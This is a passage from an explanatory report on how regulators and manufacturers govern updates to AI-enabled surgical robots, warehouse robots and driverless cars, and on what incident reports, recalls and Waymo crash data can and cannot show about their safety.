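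A plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use, and rarely covers a change to the patients or conditions the device is for. The manufacturer will probably also need a new submission if it makes a significant change that the plan does not list, makes a listed change by a different method, or revises the plan. The gallbladder robot's plan could plausibly include retraining the duct detector on more pictures of inflamed tissue. Removing the step in which the surgeon confirms the duct would be much harder to include, because it changes who makes the decision. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the FDA seize the device.

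Such a plan would miss the problem with the ten children if it set only an overall threshold, and the new detector would pass unless a reviewer objected. The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups need separate evaluation, and how they will ensure that a gain in one measure does not come with an unacceptable loss in another. But these appear in a list of questions to consider, and in the FDA's own monitor example, the change passes based on average sensitivity.

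The FDA also asks how developers will avoid learning too much about test data they use repeatedly. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 such versions and their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

### What Moon Surgical may change in Maestro

The FDA (2025) cleared a new version of Maestro, the robot that moves its own camera, on 27 June 2025, together with a plan for changes to ScoPilot, the feature that follows a chosen instrument. The public summary lists two changes. Moon Surgical may retrain the model on new data so that it recognises the existing types of instrument more accurately and in more brands. The company may also add cautery hooks, which cut and seal tissue with electric current, to the types the model recognises.

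For both changes, the company has to repeat the tests it used for the instruments already cleared and reach equivalent results. In those tests, it ran ScoPilot on separate videos that included brands absent from the training data. It calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for two scores, one reflecting how many of the model's detections were correct and the other how many of the instruments it found. The lower end of each interval had to meet the specification. This rule is cautious because a small test set gives a wide interval, which makes the specification harder to meet.

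The summary does not give the specification's figures, the number of videos, or separate results for difficult conditions such as smoke. It also does not mention whether adding cautery hooks requires retesting every older instrument, although the FDA's guidance calls for checking anything a change may affect. A surgeon can therefore learn from the summary what Moon Surgical may change, but not how many new errors an update may introduce.

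A company employee installs each new version, and users receive a release note and a new manual. Under the same clearance, Maestro gained a 5G and Wi-Fi connection, but only for sending out logs and other operating data.

Not every surgical robot has such a plan. The FDA database lists none for the da Vinci SP cleared in December 2025, so Intuitive has to use the ordinary process for significant changes to that robot.

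### Substantial and significant changes in the EU

EU law applies different tests to "substantial" and "significant" changes. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about plans for substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. For a class III device, the notified body must also approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. "Significant change" matters mainly for older devices with certificates under the previous law, which manufacturers may keep selling for a limited time only if they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. EU guidance treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, along with a closed-loop algorithm that replaces a user's input.

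The AI Act is closer to the American approach. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. Once these rules apply to medical devices in 2028, the gallbladder robot's manufacturer could use this provision for planned retraining, but it would still have to follow the Medical Device Regulation's rules on changes.

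The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly, as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to ensure the machine is stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a warehouse company that retrains a robot's detector on its own images could become responsible for the robot's conformity.

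This definition fits learned components poorly. An unplanned update that makes a detector miss more children increases the risk, but if more retraining would correct the fault, the robot may not need a new protective device. It is then unclear whether the update counts as substantial. A notified body that certified the detector's design would still have to approve changes that could affect its conformity.

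### Updating fifty robots over the air

A manufacturer can send new software to a fleet of warehouse robots overnight without prior approval from any US federal agency. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation requires a log of the safety software versions loaded after sale, kept available for five years after each upload. The log would help an investigator establish which version a robot was running when it hit a worker, but it does not prevent collisions.

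Companies often limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first. Suppose two of the 50 robots run the new detector day and night for a week and each has two encounters an hour, for a total of 672. Even if the robots detect everyone, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.45 per cent, far above the earlier target of one person in 100,000. A staged release catches gross faults, such as a detector that fails under the warehouse's lamps, but not rare ones.

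Shadow mode provides more evidence. All 50 robots run the new detector alongside the old one and log every disagreement. The old detector stays in control, so the new one's misses put nobody at greater risk. If the versions disagree as often as in the example above, the robots' 16,800 encounters in a week give engineers 84 cases to review. Engineers still won't learn about people whom both versions miss, because those cases produce no disagreement.

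If a laser scanner triggers the stop and the update affects only the planner, the scanner's certificate can remain valid. The manufacturer has to show that the new planner cannot alter the protective fields or the speed measurement that selects them.

### When the supplier changes the model

Some device manufacturers build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and may update on its own schedule. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the August 2026 discussion paper mentioned earlier, asks how manufacturers should handle such updates.

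Suppose the gallbladder robot uses such a model to turn a surgeon's spoken corrections into instructions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can influence what a device refuses to do and how it formats its output. After an update, the model might refuse sentences about cutting, or write "L gripper" where the robot's software expects "left gripper", and the surgeon would discover the change when the robot failed to respond.

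The FDA starts from the position that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whatever is known about the model. Covington reports that the agency asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls. For changes in general, the options range from keeping internal records to getting the FDA's authorisation before making the change, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the manufacturer might also have to repeat its benchmark tests whenever the underlying model changes.

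The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would give the agency confidential information, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the proposed contents include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use and that the device manufacturer would still have to prove its own product safe.

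A file would spare each manufacturer from describing a model it cannot inspect, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information. Advance notice would also be of little use if the supplier withdrew the old version before the manufacturer finished testing the new one. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, advises them to negotiate both notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version.

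Innolitics has also proposed running a fixed test every night to catch unannounced updates. The test can reveal that a model has changed, but it provides much weaker evidence that the change is safe. If an update introduces an error in one case in 1,000, a test of 500 cases has only a 39 per cent chance of including an affected case. Repeating the same cases the next night adds almost no evidence that the update is safe.

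The FDA's most contested question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product, while monitoring continues as the product changes and costs companies less at the start. This argument is reasonable for software whose mistakes a doctor can correct, but weaker for a robot that cuts ducts, because monitoring would detect a new error only after it had happened in a patient.

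Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would accept the trade, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. She adds that US quality rules require manufacturers to repeat verification when they change a design, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. She thinks the agency should first have discussed how to specify what such a device must do, because the pass criteria depend on that.

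Practical experience is too limited to settle these questions. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as having a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. The FDA took comments on the paper until 19 October.

### What to reopen in the safety case

After an update to a learned component, engineers have to work out which claims in the safety case depended on the old version. They can do this much faster if they recorded a version number with every piece of evidence.

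| Part of the safety case | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Detector test results | Repeat them, with separate results for each important group and a review of every new error |
| Stopping distance | Measure the processing delay again |
| Monitor for unfamiliar pictures | Recalculate its stored descriptions and alarm threshold |
| Proofs about the network | Run them again on the new numbers |
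| Evidence that surgeons catch errors | Repeat the study if the new errors look different |
| Operating record | Count earlier hours only as far as engineers can show that the new version is no worse |
| Brakes and scanner hardware | Keep the evidence after confirming that the update cannot affect them |

The delay is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to accuracy. In the earlier safety case, the warehouse robot had only 0.2 metres to spare when stopping for a person. If a larger, more accurate network takes an extra 0.1 seconds per picture, the robot travels another 0.2 metres before braking, which uses up the margin.

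Retraining can also make the monitor fail. It changes what the numbers in the network's internal descriptions mean, so a monitor that still uses descriptions stored before retraining may raise constant alarms or miss images it used to flag.

Engineers also have to revisit doubts that they resolved with the old evidence. One such doubt might be that the verification images contain no crouching workers. If engineers resolved it by adding such images and testing the detector on them, the images are still useful, but the old result doesn't apply to the changed detector. If developers have since used those images for training, the team needs new ones for testing.

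Even assumptions about people may need rechecking. The company assumed that 19 in 20 workers get clear of a robot that has not detected them. Workers do this partly by anticipating where the robot will go, so they have less time to move if a retrained planner makes it turn later and more sharply.

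## What incident reports and operating records show

Incident reports describe problems that occurred while a robot was in service, while operating records also count uses without incident. Surgical robots have thousands of public incident reports but few public operating records. Driverless cars have both, so they are a useful comparison.

### What an adverse event report contains

People file adverse event reports to notify a regulator that a device malfunctioned or that a patient was harmed during its use. In the US, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

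A report is not an admission of fault, because the manufacturer has to report before anyone knows the cause. According to the February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that it redacts trade secrets, and that one incident can produce several reports. The reports don't include the number of operations that went well.

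Learned components create another gap in incident reporting. Under FDA rules, a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose the gallbladder robot's specification allows its detector to mark the wrong duct once in 1,000 operations, and a surgeon notices such an error and cancels the cut. The manufacturer could argue that the robot met its specification, so there is nothing to report. The FDA might then never learn of the near misses that would reveal the most about the detector.

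Even when a report describes an error by a learned component, outsiders can rarely check it. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. The company attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each.

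### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. Before the announcement, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, Reuters found. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

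Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both have sued in Texas. They allege that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. One suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The AI Incident Database lists one of the strokes as *Incident 1436*, but its description draws on the Reuters investigation and so adds no independent evidence. No court appears to have ruled on the claims.

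Reports about TruDi rose after Acclarent added AI to it. Concluding that the AI caused harm requires several premises, including that reports became more common per operation. There were eight reports in the three years before the change, about 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years after it, or 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often in the later period, the rate per operation did not change. A fairly new product may well gain users that quickly, but there is no public count of TruDi operations.

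The conclusion also assumes that people reported the same events in the same way throughout. A new owner may have a different reporting policy, and a manufacturer may learn of an injury only through a lawsuit. It also assumes that the users and their patients were similar before and after the change. New users are often less practised, and some may take on harder cases. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to the lawsuits, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about TruDi.

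Finally, the learned function has to have been in use, and its output has to have contributed to the injury. According to Acclarent, TruDi uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and to calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the injury reports instead allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Navigation systems could track instruments before machine learning, and a poor match between the patient's head and the stored scan can put the instrument in the wrong place on the screen. The software update could still have affected tracking, but the reports don't establish that it did.

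The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't support the claim that AI injured these patients or the claim that AI is harmless. Integra could make its denial more convincing by publishing the number of operations before and after the change and identifying which functions were in use during each reported injury.

### Fourteen years of da Vinci reports

Rising incident counts can be misleading, as reports about the da Vinci surgical robot show. In 2016, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues published an analysis of 10,624 reports on surgical robots that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, nearly all of them about the da Vinci. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The yearly totals grew steeply, but so did the number of operations, and the reported rate of injury and death stayed fairly constant at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. Intuitive, the da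 Vinci's manufacturer, attributed a jump in malfunction reports from late 2012 to a change in which events it reported.

That rate probably leaves out many injuries. The Medicare study described earlier found that 0.72 per cent of robotic gallbladder removals led to a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair, almost nine times the reported rate for injuries and deaths of every kind. The two figures cover different periods and patients, and hospitals don't have to report a surgeon's mistake if the device did not contribute to it. But an estimate of how often robotic surgery harms patients would be far too low if it were based on the FDA's reports.

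Many of the malfunctions were mechanical or electrical, such as broken instrument pieces falling into the patient or sparks jumping from an instrument to tissue. Robots with learned components can have these faults too, so a total for "AI devices" includes many problems unrelated to AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on such devices from between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them, about 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A report that mentions only "wrong position shown" could also describe a software error.

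### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a product that breaks the FDA's rules. For software, it may just mean an update. A recall is better evidence of a defect than an adverse event report because the company has accepted that something needs fixing.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 79 of those recalls (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance. They describe this as about double the rate earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices.

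The 43 per cent is a share of recalls, and only 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year. The study counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a fault in software shared by five devices would count as five recalls. The study's design partly explains the early timing, because any recall by November of a device cleared in January 2024 would be an early one. The comparison group came from a study of devices authorised between 2008 and 2017, which may have had more time for late recalls.

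The causes are similarly hard to interpret. Manufacturers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which could come from a learned component or an ordinary sensor. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to come from an algorithm.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of manufacturer. If that link is causal, requiring clinical studies before sale would prevent some recalls. But Lee and colleagues had no data on how often each device was used, and heavy use gives a company more chances to discover a fault. A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

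A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found weaker evidence for the link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had a recall, with a median time to recall of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no difference. The earlier study found 60 recalled devices, although it covered almost the same period and a similar number of devices. A difference that large suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers match devices to recalls.

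### Injuries from mobile robots

US employers must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. A warehouse company has this duty even if another company made the robot.

In a 2024 study, Sanders, Şener and Chen searched OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots, 23 of them with mobile robots. Those 23 accidents injured 27 people, mainly by breaking bones in their legs and feet.

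The true number of injuries is certainly higher. A worker with a broken toe who goes home the same day doesn't appear in these reports, and neither do workers in states such as California that run their own safety programmes. The reports are usually a few sentences long, so readers can seldom tell whether the robot failed to detect the worker, detected the worker too late or could not brake in time. Nobody knows how many hours the robots ran, so the 23 accidents are not enough to judge whether their safety record is good or poor.

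### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, voluntarily publishes its mileage, a figure missing from the warehouse data. Companies that operate driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not how far the cars drive. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

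Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using police crash records and traffic estimates from the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without this weighting, the comparison would be unfair to a taxi service that works mostly in busy city centres, which have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

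*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, they counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion human-driven miles.

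| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% fewer |

The first row depends partly on the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

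Teoh and colleagues acknowledged that driverless taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Empty cars cannot explain the whole gap, because Waymo's figures include people outside the car, and an airbag can open whether or not anyone is inside. The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is suitable for testing whether the taxis improve on today's traffic, but it does not show that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

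The results vary between cities. The independent analysis found that Waymo's cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence.

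Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of its recorded miles describe cars unlike today's (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua, 2026). Retrained surgical robots have the same problem. Waymo acknowledges that it combines software versions, but says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons and that recent miles make up most of the total. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the service so far, but it cannot establish that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones.

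### Closed lanes

Although Waymo's cars did better than human drivers on average, they kept making the same mistake on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described cars driving past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. In June 2026, after this had happened at least 13 times, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix the software, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It had already paused freeway rides, and it gradually resumed them from late July.

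On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It told Fortune that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

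Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes and might not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the recall filing covers 11 entries into closed lanes and contains no final fix.

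The 82 per cent figure excludes freeways, so the freeway failures do not contradict it. Entering a closure without hitting anything would not affect a crash rate either. But even a figure that included freeways and injured road workers could fail to reveal a high risk to those workers. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 67 injury crashes, which matches Waymo's rate. If its cars also entered 25 construction closures a year, and one of those entries injured a worker, the total would be 68. The fleet would still have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but each entry into a closure would carry a 4 per cent chance of injuring a worker.

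If one car misses a sign, other cars running the same software may miss it too, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it. Fifty warehouse robots with the same detector, or all gallbladder robots with the same software version, can also share a weakness. The operator of such a fleet therefore has to track failures in each type of situation as well as the average failure rate, and retest the affected situation after a fix.

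California's regulators acted before anyone was hurt because they knew where the cars had gone and could recognise a dangerous pattern. A regulator of surgical robots could do the same only if it learned about near misses.

### Records that would answer these questions for surgery

A surgical robot could record most of the missing facts by logging the procedure, software version and learned functions used in each operation. Researchers could then calculate an injury rate for each version and see whether injuries were more common with a function switched on.

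Synchronised video and motion records would help establish causes. For the gallbladder robot, they would include the camera picture, the duct the detector marked, the instruments' movements and the moment the surgeon approved or stopped an action. After an injury, investigators could tell whether the detector marked the wrong duct, the surgeon overruled a correct suggestion or a clip slipped. Investigators could also use the records to count how often surgeons stop the robot from making a mistake. With similar recordings of the two TruDi operations, experts could compare the instrument's position on the screen with its actual position, if the recordings showed where the instrument really was.

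Someone would also have to follow patients long enough to catch late injuries, and compare them with similar patients who had ordinary surgery. Suppose surgeons use the robot mostly for easy cases, so that 80 per cent of its patients are low-risk. With the Medicare study's keyhole injury rates for low-risk and high-risk patients, the fair benchmark is

0.8 × 0.15% + 0.2 × 0.33% ≈ 0.19%.

A robot with an injury rate of 0.21 per cent would look slightly safer than keyhole surgery, which has an overall rate of 0.23 per cent, but it would be slightly worse than keyhole surgery for the patients it treats. Waymo's weighting by location corrects for the same kind of problem.

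Manufacturers could learn still more by releasing an update to hospitals in random order. If injuries rose at each hospital only after it received the update, the update would be the likely cause. A rise everywhere at once would probably have another cause, such as a change in reporting. This comparison would have been far more informative about TruDi than the totals before and after 2021, though detecting a rise in rare injuries would still require many hospitals.

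Detailed records have drawbacks. Patients may not want recordings of their operations to leave the hospital, and surgeons may worry that a lawyer will use them in court. Raw reports also need careful sorting. The insurance institute's researchers removed about a quarter of the driverless-car reports before their analysis and judged only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Standard fields for the software version, the function in use and the outcome would reduce that work.

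Usage counts would be cheaper to collect and would reveal little about individual patients. EU rules already require manufacturers of most surgical robots to include sales volumes in regular safety reports and, where practicable, how often people use the device, but these reports are not normally public. US rules generally don't require manufacturers to publish such counts. Driverless-car companies don't have to publish their mileage either, and Waymo was the only one for which the insurance institute could calculate a crash rate.
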